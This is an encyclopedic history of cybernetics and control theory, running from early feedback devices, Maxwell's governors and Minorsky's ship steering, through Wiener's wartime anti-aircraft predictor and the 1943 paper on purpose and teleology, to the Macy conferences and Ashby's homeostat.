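# Cybernetics and control theory: the study of goal-directed machines apart from how they are built

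## Feedback control before 1940

Cybernetics is the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it and set it out in a 1948 book. It studies how a machine, an animal or an organisation reaches a goal and maintains it despite disturbances. The founders ignored what such a system is made of, and often how it is arranged inside, because they thought an anti-aircraft gun and a nervous system might obey the same laws. People have disagreed ever since about how much anyone can learn about a goal this way, most recently over AI agents.

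The founders of cybernetics inherited a body of engineering that later became control theory, the mathematical and engineering study of how to make a system's variables behave as wanted. Most of its central ideas existed by 1940, but the people who held them worked in separate trades and seldom read one another's work.

### A heated room

Engineers call the thing they want to control the plant. In a heated room, the plant is the room and its heater, the input is the heater's power, and the output is the room's temperature. The reference value, or set point, is the temperature the system should hold, say 20 degrees. The error is the reference value minus the actual temperature. A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the reference value, such as a cold night. The controller is the part that sets the heater's power and so counters disturbances. Outside engineering,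 it is usually called a regulator.

An open-loop controller sets the input without measuring the result. For example, a heater may run at a fixed power that keeps a room 20 degrees warmer than the street. When the street is at 0 degrees the room is at 20, but when the street falls to −10 the room falls to 10. A closed-loop controller uses the reading from a thermometer in the room to adjust the heater. Negative feedback uses the measured gap between the present state and the goal to reduce that gap. In positive feedback the gap makes itself larger, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. According to Bennett's *A Brief History of Automatic Control*, radio engineers of the 1920s coined the word "feedback" for unwanted positive feedback, in which a signal leaked from an amplifier's output back to its input.

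Suppose now that the controller makes the heater's power proportional to the error. Two numbers matter: how much power the controller adds for each degree of error, and how many degrees each unit of power lifts the room above the outside temperature. Their product is the loop gain, L. Once everything has settled,

room = outside + L × (reference − room),

and collecting the terms in "room" gives

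room = (outside + L × reference) / (1 + L).

With a reference temperature of 20 degrees and an outside temperature of 0, a loop gain of L = 9 keeps the room at 18 degrees, and L = 99 keeps it at 19.8. If the outside temperature then falls by 10 degrees, the room cools by 1 degree with L = 9 and by 0.1 with L = 99, compared with 10 degrees without feedback. The loop divides the effect of the disturbance by 1 + L. It cannot remove the error completely, because a heater whose power is proportional to the error gives no heat when the error is zero.

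### Governors

Feedback devices are much older than any theory of them. *The Origins of Feedback Control* (Mayr, 1970) begins with a water clock of the third century BC, in which a float restricted the inflow as the water rose. The steam-engine governor made feedback familiar. In May 1788 Matthew Boulton saw a whirling pendulum in a London mill, where it pressed the millstones together as they sped up, and he described it to his partner James Watt. By November Watt had a version for his engine, and the partners asked their first customers to keep the governor out of sight. Two balls on hinged arms turned with the shaft. When the engine ran faster, they swung outward and a linkage partly closed the steam valve.

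Watt's governor had the heater's defect. Give the engine a heavier load and it settled at a lower speed, closer to the wanted one than it would have been without the governor, but still wrong. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, put this into an equation. If P is the driving power, R the resistance, V the normal speed and F the strength of the correction, the machine settles at

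speed = V + (P − R) / F.

A larger F shrinks the discrepancy, but no finite F eliminates it. Maxwell called such devices moderators. He kept the name governor for a machine in which the correction keeps growing while the speed is too high and reverses when the speed is too low. Such a machine can settle only at the normal speed. Engineers now call this integral action because the correction follows the accumulated error. Much later, theorists interpreted the accumulated quantity as a model of a constant disturbance.

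### Too much correction

The heater formula seems to recommend as large a loop gain as money can buy. But the formula gives the temperature at which the room settles, and takes for granted that it does settle. Heat needs time to reach the thermometer. Let the controller read the error, apply a correction worth g times that error, wait for the correction to arrive, and read again. What remains of the error after each step is (1 − g) times what was there before. Starting from an error of 4 degrees:

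| g | Multiplier (1 − g) | Successive errors | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | settles |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | swings and settles |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | swings ever wider |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 4, 6, 9, 13.5 | runs away |

Any g between 0 and 2 eventually reduces the error. The last row shows positive feedback, where the correction points the wrong way. In the row for g = 2.5, the feedback is negative and every correction points the right way, but the corrections are too strong for the delay and make the system unstable.

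Maxwell listed the same four possibilities for an engine: a disturbance may grow, die away, oscillate with growing swings or oscillate with shrinking ones. His machines moved continuously, so he used terms of the form e^(nt) instead of a multiplier, where n is a root of an equation whose coefficients depend on the machine. In a good governor, every root must be negative or, if complex, have a negative real part.

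He worked this out for a governor built by Fleeming Jenkin, which had served to steady a spinning coil in the experiments that fixed the ohm, as the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* records. In Jenkin's design an excess of speed turned a loose wheel, and the wheel tightened a brake. The motion is stable when

(F/M + Y/B) × Y > G,

where M is the inertia of the machine, B the inertia of the wheel, F the strength with which a speed error acts, Y the viscous drag on the wheel and G the braking added for each unit the wheel turns. Raise G alone and the inequality must eventually fail. Jenkin had met the failure in practice: as he made the regulation more and more rapid, the governor broke into what Maxwell called "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. The cure in the formula is more drag, and Maxwell suggested hanging a weight in a viscous liquid.

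In "On Governors" (1868), James Clerk Maxwell said he would treat governors "without entering into any details of mechanism", but he did so only in ignoring what the machine was made of. He grouped all resistances proportional to velocity as viscosity, "whatever be their true origin", and used the letter Y whether the resistance came from oil, water or air. He still wrote separate equations for different designs, depending on which part pushed on which.

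Maxwell could not complete the analysis for more complicated machines, and he appealed to mathematicians. Edward Routh in Cambridge (1877) and Adolf Hurwitz in Zurich (1895) independently found a test for stability that uses only the coefficients of the equation, so engineers do not have to solve it. Few engineers noticed, and Bennett writes that the profession absorbed Maxwell's paper only in the early twentieth century.

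### Ships, telephone lines and servomechanisms

The rudder of a large ship was too heavy for a man to move quickly, so steam engines moved it. Some of these engines ran in a closed loop from 1866, when J. McFarlane Gray patented one for the *Great Eastern*. The French engineer Jean Joseph Farcot called his own devices of this sort *servo-moteurs*, the source of the English word "servomechanism", which means a powered device that follows a target by correcting its own error. A helmsman still chose the target, and replacing him too required a description of what a good helmsman does.

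Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian naval engineer who had emigrated to the United States, did so in a paper of 1922. Bennett (1984), in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*, reconstructs the argument. For small deviations from the course the ship obeys

A × (angular acceleration) + B × (rate of turn) + k × (rudder angle) = D,

where A is the ship's inertia, B the friction of the water against turning, k the power of the rudder and D the disturbing force of wind and sea. Earlier inventors had set the rudder angle in proportion to the deviation, and the method served small boats and failed on big ships. Minorsky could explain why. As ships get larger, friction increases more slowly than inertia, and the swings die out too slowly. His remedy was to add a term proportional to the rate of turn, which an instrument called a gyrometer could measure. Put into the equation, that term simply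 adds to B. The rudder supplies the drag that the water does not, much as Maxwell's viscous liquid did for the governor.

In a steady wind, if the rudder angle is m times the deviation, the ship holds a course that is wrong by D/(km), the same kind of error as the heater's shortfall. Minorsky found that the error disappears when the controller sets the rudder's speed of movement instead of its angle. This is called integral action. The standard industrial controller still combines terms in the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

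In 1923 the US Navy let Minorsky try a simpler version of his automatic steering gear, without the integral term, on the battleship *New Mexico*. At first the ship kept yawing by 2 degrees to either side. After Minorsky added a term for angular acceleration, the rudder held the course with movements of no more than 2 or 3 degrees. The Navy still removed the gear because the crews did not want it. Meanwhile, the Sperry Company sold many automatic pilots based on Elmer Sperry's intuition. One of the company's directors called a key part of the mechanism "an unscientific dodge" that he had been unable to analyze mathematically. Minorsky finally showed in 1937 that it amounted to an acceleration term.

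Telephone engineers came to feedback from a quite different problem. A long line needed many amplifiers in series, each built from vacuum tubes that distorted the signal and drifted with age, and the faults accumulated. In August 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories saw a way out. He would build an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and throw the excess away by feeding part of the output back in opposition to the input. If the bare amplifier multiplies a signal by A, and the circuit subtracts a fraction b of the output from the input, the whole multiplies by

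A / (1 + A × b).

With A = 100,000 and b = 0.01, the amplification is 99.9. If the tubes deteriorate until A is only 50,000, it is still 99.8. The amplification now depends almost entirely on b, which a few stable passive components can set, and the loop divides the distortion by 1 + A × b, just as the heater's loop divided the effect of the cold. Friedland (1999), in *Introduction to stabilized feed-back amplifiers*, credits the design with robust performance from primitive tubes. Feedback had made the amplifier's precision largely independent of the quality of its tubes.

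Feedback could make an amplifier oscillate, which telephone engineers called singing. In *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, Black (1934) gave a design principle for avoiding it, and his colleague Harry Nyquist had supplied the theory in 1932. To test a loop, an engineer cuts it open, sends in a pure tone, and measures how strong and how late the tone comes back, then repeats this for other frequencies. A tone delayed by half a cycle reinforces the input instead of opposing it as the designer intended. If it also comes back at least as strong as it went in, the loop will ordinarily sing by itself. For an exact criterion, Nyquist plotted the measurements as a curve and proved that stability depends on whether the curve encircles one critical point.

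Bissell points out in *A History of Automatic Control* that the test needs no mathematical model of the amplifier, because measured points are enough. An engineer could therefore judge the stability of a black box, a system studied only through its inputs and outputs. However, the engineer still has to know where the loop runs in order to cut it.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harold Hazen needed fast and accurate servomechanisms for calculating machines. Science News reported in *From the July 29, 1933, issue* that his device finished a correction within a twentieth of a second and did not oscillate about its target. Bennett (1984), in *Harold Hazen and the Theory and Design of Servomechanisms*, ranks Hazen's 1934 theoretical paper with those of Maxwell and Nyquist for influence, although it contained no stability analysis. Bissell observes that Hazen seems to have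 known Nyquist's work, but like almost all his contemporaries he did not see how closely a servomechanism resembles a feedback amplifier.

### One diagram for many machines

Engineers of the time had, in Bennett's words, "no common language in which to discuss problems". Marine engineers thought in terms of torques, while telephone engineers thought in terms of frequencies. Some had noticed that parts were interchangeable. In *Automatic steering device*, a 1918 patent application, Minorsky remarks that the member controlling the helm may work a steam valve, a hydraulic valve or the current supply of an electric motor, but this remark did not amount to a method.

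The method was the block diagram. Each component becomes a box and each signal an arrow, and the feedback path is an arrow that runs from the output back to the start, where the diagram subtracts it from the reference value. Mayr draws the ancient water clock in this way: the water level moves the float, the float moves the valve, the valve alters the inflow, and the inflow alters the level. Write a variable on each arrow and a function in each box, and the picture turns into an equation. If the controller's box multiplies by C and the plant's by P, and d is the output that the disturbance alone would produce, then

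output = (d + C × P × reference) / (1 + C × P).

This is the heater's equation, with L = C × P. The output may be the speed of a steam engine, the position of a hydraulic ram or the voltage of an electrical generator. Only the numbers and units in the boxes change, provided each component responds in proportion to its input. For signals that vary in time, each box must contain a transfer function, which is a rule for every frequency, instead of a single number.

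Engineers were late to adopt a common diagram for feedback systems, and Watt and Maxwell did not use one. A drawing in Black's 1934 paper, which Bissell reproduces, showed an amplifier and its feedback circuit as separate boxes with the signals marked between them, but it depicted a telephone amplifier rather than control systems in general. Hazen's group at MIT, which he led with Gordon Brown, began to develop the use of block diagrams for control systems between 1935 and 1940. Albert Hall did not combine these diagrams with Nyquist's test until 1943, under pressure from wartime work on gun control.

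### Material and internal organisation

Control systems made of different materials can have the same block diagram, as two early thermostats show. In the early seventeenth century Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch engineer in England, regulated a furnace with a vessel of alcohol sealed by mercury. Heat expanded the alcohol vapour, which pushed up the mercury, and a float on the mercury closed a damper to reduce the fire. In 1783 the Parisian inventor Bonnemain used an iron rod inside a lead tube. The two metals expand by different amounts when heated, and the difference moved the damper. In both devices, a change in temperature produces a movement that adjusts the damper, which changes the fire and so the temperature. The devices differ chiefly in what they are made of, though Mayr judges Bonnemain's far superior.

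Internal organisation is how a system's parts, states and steps are arranged, whatever they are made of. Together with the material, it makes up the implementation. Two windmills had differently organised mechanisms for keeping their speed within bounds in a changing wind. In Edmund Lee's mill of 1745, a counterweight held the sails into the wind, and the sails tilted back when the wind pressed too hard. In Thomas Mead's of 1787, a whirling pendulum measured the speed of rotation and reduced the area of the sails as the speed rose. Mayr counts only Mead's as feedback, because nothing in Lee's mechanism measures speed.

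The equation still applies when a system is built from different materials, because its diagram stays the same. If two systems are organised differently, their diagrams differ, and the equation doesn't guarantee that they are alike even if they have behaved alike so far. For example, one room has a thermostat with its thermometer in the street, which supplies the power needed to raise the room from the outside temperature to 20 degrees. Another has the earlier feedback thermostat, with L = 99. Through a winter in which only the weather varies, the first room stays at 20 degrees and the second stays within a few tenths of a degree of that. Then someone leaves a window open in each room, so that a unit of power warms it only half as much as before. When it is 0 degrees in the street, the first room drops to 10 degrees, while the second stays at 19.6.

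## 1940–1943: Purpose defined by behaviour

A heater can respond to the room's present temperature, but an anti-aircraft gun crew in 1940 had to aim at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. According to Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach the aircraft's height, and the aircraft might fly two miles in that time. Nobody could correct the shell's course after firing. Crews already had predictors, analogue computers that calculated where to aim from a target's estimated height, speed and direction. These worked reasonably well against bombers, which flew slowly and fairly straight, but much less well against fighters, which could turn suddenly.

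In September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, offering to help. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994), a much-discussed history of what followed, opens with this letter. Wiener proposed an electrical network that would predict an attacking aircraft's position several seconds ahead. By November he had tested the idea on four invented flight paths, using one of Bush's mechanical calculating machines in place of the network. In January 1941 he hired Julian Bigelow, an engineer and pilot.

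### Forecasting an aircraft

The network was to take in the aircraft's past motion and put out a correction equal to how far the aircraft would move from its present position before the shell arrived. Wiener chose the correction by statistics. Galison explains the rule with ten aircraft that have flown the same path up to now and then separate. For any point in the sky, one can square each aircraft's distance from it two seconds later and add up the ten squares. The best prediction is the point with the smallest sum, which is the average of the ten positions. If half the pilots turn left and half turn right, that point lies straight ahead, where there is no aircraft. The rule minimises the average squared miss, which does not necessarily maximise hits.

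How far ahead such a forecast can reach depends on how long the past remains informative. Take a quantity x that varies around zero, such as an aircraft's sideways distance from a straight course, and forecast its later value as c times its present value. If ρ is the correlation between the two values, the average squared error, as a share of the variance of x, is

1 − 2cρ + c².

This is smallest when c = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². Suppose the correlation is 0.9 after one second and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further second. Older measurements then do not improve the best linear forecast, and the results are as follows.

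| Seconds ahead | Best forecast, as a multiple of the present value | Share of the variance left as error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.9^20, about 0.12 | 98.5% |

If the aircraft is 100 metres off the line now, the best forecast puts it 12 metres off in 20 seconds. The error of that forecast is 98.5% of the variance, hardly better than the 100% from a machine that ignored the deviation and always forecast zero. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Wiener's data, but they show how a statistical predictor can do very well one second ahead and be almost worthless at twenty.

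### Pilot and gunner as servomechanisms

Wiener expected a pilot's flight to be regular for two reasons. Bigelow pointed out that the airframe and the air restrict what a pilot can do, since too violent a turn may break the aircraft. Wiener also believed that people under stress repeat their actions. He and Bigelow described the pilot as a servomechanism. In their account, the pilot tries to hold a course or complete a turn, the aircraft responds late, and the pilot corrects harder the further the aircraft is from its intended path.

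They treated the gunner the same way. A gunner takes time to decide and to move the controls, and the gun takes time to turn. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison explains that only the combined result mattered. If an aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, the prediction was the same whether the cause was the design, the pilot or the wind.

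Wiener said he needed to describe people and machines in the same terms to treat the whole problem mathematically. He chose mechanical terms because he thought engineers understood the machinery of gun-pointing far better than psychologists understood gunners. This is a good practical reason for choosing a model, but it does not show that people are servomechanisms.

To collect data, Bigelow built a laboratory test in which a person used a control stick to try to keep one spot of light on top of another that raced across the walls of a room. The stick responded with a lag, so every correction came late. Historians disagree about whom this person represented. Galison thinks the subjects stood in for pilots controlling a sluggish aircraft. Malapi-Nelson, following biographers of Wiener who quote Bigelow's own explanation from 1941, thinks they represented gunners chasing an enemy aircraft.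 Malapi-Nelson has the better evidence. If he is right, the records showed how people chase a target but gave no direct information about how pilots avoid being hit.

Each subject's earlier movements predicted that person's later ones well but were of little use for predicting another subject's. A predictor in the field would therefore have had to learn each pilot's movements anew from the few seconds of flight it had observed.

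George Stibitz, a mathematician who inspected the project, saw the predictor at work on 1 July 1942 and found its predictions one second ahead "positively uncanny". Warren Weaver, whose section of the National Defense Research Committee funded the work, threatened to bring a hacksaw and cut through the table legs to look for hidden wires. But the predictor could not predict more than two seconds ahead. Stibitz also noted that it rested on behaviouristic ideas, because it forecast an organism's actions from past behaviour without any study of the organism's structure.

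### Why nobody used it

Weaver was also funding a simpler predictor, which Hendrik Bode was developing at Bell Laboratories. It calculated the aircraft's future position from measured angles and distances, repeated the calculation every ten seconds and used no statistics. To compare the two, Wiener and Bigelow obtained second-by-second records of two real flights, numbers 303 and 304, and worked on them for five months. Wiener's method did barely better than Bode's on flight 303 and slightly worse on flight 304, according to Malapi-Nelson, who gives no count of hits for either method. Two flights would be too few to establish a small difference, but they were enough to show that the statistics had not produced the large improvement that would have justified a more complicated machine.

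Engineers could build Bode's predictor from parts they already had. It did not need to be very accurate, because fragments from a shell that burst nearby could still damage an aircraft. Wiener thought that his own method could improve only with statistics from many more flights, perhaps hundreds, and that the calculations would occupy the whole country's computing facilities, so he hesitated to recommend more research before the end of the war.

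In Galison's account, Wiener considered three causes of the failure: poor tracking data, the use of only 10 seconds of past flight, and the chance that the pilot would change course during the 20 seconds of the shell's flight. He was convinced the last was the main cause. A pilot may decide to turn after the gun has fired, and a record of his earlier flight can at best show that such a turn is probable.

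The mathematics remained in use after the machine was abandoned. Wiener set it out in a secret 1942 manuscript, which engineers nicknamed the "Yellow Peril" for its yellow cover and its difficulty. The manuscript was published openly in 1949.

### Behaviour without structure

While the predictor was still under construction, Wiener consulted an old friend, the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, about machines that swung out of control. Rosenblueth knew patients whose hands swung in much the same way. He presented the group's ideas at a small scientific meeting in New York in May 1942, and the group published them in a philosophy journal in January 1943. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is seven pages long and does not mention the predictor.

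"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) begins by defining the behaviouristic method, which considers an object apart from its surroundings and examines its output and how that output relates to its input. The output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and the input is any outside event that modifies the object. The method leaves out the object's structure and internal organisation. The paper calls this omission "fundamental" because it separates the method from the alternative, which studies the inside of the object and treats its dealings with the surroundings as incidental.

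Rosenblueth and colleagues call that alternative the "functional" method, meaning the study of a thing's internal structure. When they write that the functional study of machines and organisms "reveals deep differences", they mean that the two differ inside, although their behaviour may fall into the same classes. The word can mislead a modern reader because later writers, especially in the philosophy of mind, use "function" in nearly the opposite sense, for what a system does. In that later sense, two systems can be functionally alike although they are built differently.

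"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" lists differences between organisms and machines in both material and internal organisation. Organisms consist largely of colloids and proteins, and machines chiefly of metals. A television system of the time scanned an image point by point, as if it had a retina with a single cone, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side. This difference in organisation does not depend on material, since a scanning device built from protein would still scan. The paper calls both kinds of difference "functional" and sets them aside together, without a separate argument for ignoring organisation.

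### The classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Since this covers almost everything, the paper divides behaviour by a series of questions. Each question in the table applies only to behaviour for which the previous answer was yes.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
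| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine that steers towards a moving light | Non-feedback: a frog striking at a fly |
| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

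The authors define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this means hitting the ship. A clock runs in good order and serves its owner's purpose, but it has no final condition towards which it moves. People use guns for a purpose too, but they can also fire them at random, so the authors deny that the purpose belongs to the gun, whereas they call the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful.

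"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) concedes that defining purposeful behaviour as behaviour that can be interpreted as directed to a goal is vague, and it defends the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth but does not choose which muscles to contract. The paper suggests that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor regions because the electrode sets off the movement without the purpose. But this defence relies on physiology and on people's knowledge of their own actions, neither of which is available to someone who records only inputs and outputs. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition would count even a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve as purposeful.

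The third question concerns feedback, which in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" means negative feedback. The paper's example of positive feedback is an amplifier with feedback, an odd choice, since Black's telephone amplifier used negative feedback. The paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, yet it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. It reconciles the two by timing. Signals from the goal are needed at some point, but in the non-feedback class none of them alters the movement once it has begun. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that a nerve impulse would hardly have time to pass from the eye through the brain to the muscles. The gun crew were in a similar position, because no signal from the aircraft could change the course of a shell in flight.

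The frog example also shows that the classification is hard to apply by observation alone. A successful strike at a motionless fly can look the same whether or not the frog could correct it on the way. An observer could find out by moving the fly mid-strike, changing the input and watching the output. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues instead from the speed of nerve impulses, which is a fact about the inside of the frog.

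The fourth question separates an animal that follows its target from one that heads it off. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information about place but not time. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then ranks predictions by order. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it must foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. Anti-aircraft fire therefore needs at least second-order prediction.

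"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" returns to internal organisation to explain what limits prediction. To follow a moving light predictively, a machine needs both a photoelectric cell and a structure that can interpret the cell's output. The paper considers it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog does not permit predictions of the third or fourth order, and suggests that this limit may account for part of the gap between humans and other mammals. It reports no experiment on this. Under this proposal, tests of behaviour would establish what an animal can do, and its internal organisation would explain why it can do no more.

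Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow present their classification of behaviour as one of several that would serve equally well. Each division picks out one feature that interested them and groups together everything that lacks it. They could also have classified behaviour as linear or non-linear, or as continuous or discontinuous. They chose their scheme because it draws attention to prediction and purpose, and because it applies to both machines and living organisms "regardless of the complexity of the behavior". They accept that some narrow kinds of behaviour are found in only one of the two groups, since no machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary and no known animal rolls on wheels. But they had found no difference in kind that would require separate methods of study.

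### A trembling hand

The article's most concrete scientific proposal concerns a disease. The article describes a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots in ever wider swings, like the unstable governors that Maxwell had analysed, until it misses the light.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then describe a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. At rest the patient shows no obvious disturbance. When a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets nearer, until the water spills. They "venture to suggest" that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement.

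Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow based their claim about the cerebellum only on the resemblance between patients' swinging movements and those of a machine with unstable feedback. They measured no delays or strengths of correction in patients, and growing swings show that a loop is unstable but not which part has failed. To connect the swings with the cerebellum, they also needed to know where the patients' brains were damaged, which the behaviouristic method leaves out. Studying behaviour gave them a hypothesis about the cerebellum that could be tested only by studying the organ and its connections.

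### Teleology without backward causation

Teleology is the explanation of things by their purposes. Scientists distrusted it because many people took it to mean that a later event, the goal, causes an earlier one, the action. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had been right to reject backward causation, but had discarded the useful concept of purpose along with it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) restricts the word "teleological" to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Such behaviour requires no influence from the future. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, continually receives signals from a ship that indicate how far off course it is, and its rudder moves to correct the error. Each cause comes before its effect, and the signals steer the torpedo even if it never hits the ship.

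A teleological system can therefore be fully deterministic. The article contrasts teleology with non-teleology, meaning behaviour that no such feedback controls. Malapi-Nelson writes that the article argued for reviving the notion of a final cause, though without any metaphysical force. The article itself is more cautious, calling the final cause a vague concept, placing the debate about it beyond its scope, and defining purpose independently of causality, "initial or final".

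### How much came from the war?

Galison argues that the anti-aircraft problem shaped cybernetics as a whole. A gunner could not see or question the enemy pilot and could observe only the aircraft's movements. Wiener therefore treated pilot and aircraft as a single black box. He then applied the same description to the Allied gunner, to the human body and eventually to people in general. In Galison's view, the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices remains "indissolubly tied" to this history.

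Other historians place less weight on Wiener and his enemy pilot. In *Between Human and Machine* (2004), David Mindell traced feedback and control engineering before cybernetics. Scherffig's *The Human Being as a Servo* draws on Mindell and Bennett to argue that the standard history repeats Wiener's own version and omits the engineers who worked closest to him. By the 1930s, engineers at MIT and Bell Laboratories were already describing parts of their systems, some of them people, by inputs and outputs. An early calculating machine at MIT needed two operators to follow curves by hand, a task much like following an aircraft with a gunsight.

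Harold Hazen, who had worked on that machine, wrote to Weaver that fire-control engineers needed to understand "the human being as a servo". Weaver's committee set up a research programme. Enoch Ferrell of Bell Laboratories applied Nyquist's stability test to human operators. In Britain the engineer Arnold Tustin described an operator by an equation in which the correction depends, after a delay, on the error and its rate of change. Minorsky had used the same two terms, error and rate of change, for steering a ship. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, working on the same problem, concluded that a human operator behaves basically like a servo that corrects at intervals. Wiener and Bigelow visited some of the American laboratories doing this research.

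This evidence weakens the part of Galison's argument that depends on the enemy. Hazen and Tustin were interested in operators on their own side, whom they could observe and question. They treated these people as servos to calculate how a whole gun-control system would behave, which did not require a hidden opponent. The connection with war still holds, because the research served gunnery, the US Navy sent officers to Hazen for training, and Scherffig himself observes that research on servomechanisms was always military research as well.

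Wiener and his co-authors took a more general approach than Hazen, who wanted to know how one human link affected a gun. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering argues that the new field began with the decision to extend negative feedback as far as it would go, from servomechanisms to organisms and intentional action. He credits much of this thinking to Rosenblueth. The 1943 article thus had a source unrelated to aircraft, since Rosenblueth had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, whose 1932 book introduced biologists to homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state.

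Galison is more cautious in the interview than in the article. He told Najafi that as a historian he would never claim that something had to happen as it did. He stressed that thousands of engineers and scientists came out of the war with experience of feedback and black boxes, and understood at once what Wiener was talking about. This helps explain why cybernetics spread so quickly, regardless of where Wiener got the idea. Galison also grants that the idea found other uses. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who heard Rosenblueth speak in New York in 1942, later used feedback to describe how societies work.

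## 1946–1953: The first goal-seeking machines

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, an American medical charity, paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953. The American Society for Cybernetics dates the first to 8 and 9 March 1946, in New York. The subject was feedback and "circular causal systems", in which an effect comes back and alters its own cause. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the conferences. The website Information Philosopher lists a core group of 21, including Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow, the mathematicians John von Neumann and Walter Pitts, the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, and the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó. Hayles (2016), in *Boundary Disputes*, treats these meetings as the forum in which humans, animals and machines came to be described in the same terms: feedback loops, signal transmission and goal-seeking.

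Some of the speakers had built machines. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories presented one that solved a maze. Two Englishmen also came, Ross Ashby in 1952 and Grey Walter in 1953.

### Messages without matter

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, took the field's name from the Greek word for a steersman, partly in honour of Maxwell's paper on governors, since "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. The book's main claim is that control and communication are one subject. A heater can correct a cold room only if it receives a signal about the temperature, so delay and noise, which are problems in telephone engineering, are also problems in control. A late signal can make the temperature swing up and down, and a noisy one makes the heater correct errors that do not exist.

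Wiener also held that information is neither matter nor energy. He measured it by the alternatives a message rules out. If a room is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures, a signal that identifies the actual one carries log₂ 8 = 3 units of information, now called bits. The amount is the same whether the signal travels as pulses in a wire or as holes in a card. The signal's energy also matters little, because a signal of a thousandth of a watt can switch a thousand-watt heater that draws its power from elsewhere. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* likewise states that, for both organisms and machines, the problem concerned signals in closed paths and energy was immaterial.

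Every message needs some matter or energy to carry it, but the measure of information is the same for all carriers. This is a good reason to ignore what a machine is made of, but not how it is organised internally. The same three bits can keep the room's temperature steady or overheat the room, depending on where the wire leads and whether it is connected the right way round.

### The homeostat

In March 1948 the psychiatrist Ashby finished a machine called the homeostat at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) uses a kitten's behavior near a fire to introduce the problem the homeostat was meant to solve. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later it sits close enough to be warmed but not burned. An engineer chooses a governor's connections so that its corrections go in the right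 direction, but nobody does this for the kitten's brain. Ashby wanted a machine that would find the right connections for itself.

He began by defining adaptation in terms of stability. An animal survives only while certain "essential variables", such as its body temperature, stay within limits. Its behaviour is adapted if the animal and its environment together form a stable system that keeps these variables within their limits.

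The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The variable to keep within bounds was each magnet's angle from its central position. The magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the wire's voltage depended on the angle. A valve turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the deviation. Each unit sent its current to the other three and could also feed it back to itself. Incoming currents passed through coils that turned the unit's magnet. For each incoming current, one control set the direction of its effect and another set its strength.

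This was the fast loop: the magnets moved, the currents changed, and the changed currents moved the magnets again. Because water resisted the movement, a magnet's speed was roughly proportional to the total push on it. If x₁ to x₄ are the four deviations, then for the first magnet

speed of x₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄,

and three similar equations govern the others. The sixteen numbers *a* describe the wiring. With some values all four magnets return to the centre after a push, and with others they run away from it.

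Two magnets are enough to show why. Let each return to the centre when left alone, and let each also push the other:

speed of x₁ = −x₁ + a × x₂

speed of x₂ = −x₂ + b × x₁

The roots are n = −1 ± √(ab), so by Maxwell's 1868 test the pair is stable exactly when ab is less than 1. With a = 2 and b = −2, the product is −4 and the magnets settle. Reversing one connection, so that b = +2, makes the product 4. One root is then +1, so a small deviation grows without limit. Reversing *a* as well brings the product back to −4 and restores stability.

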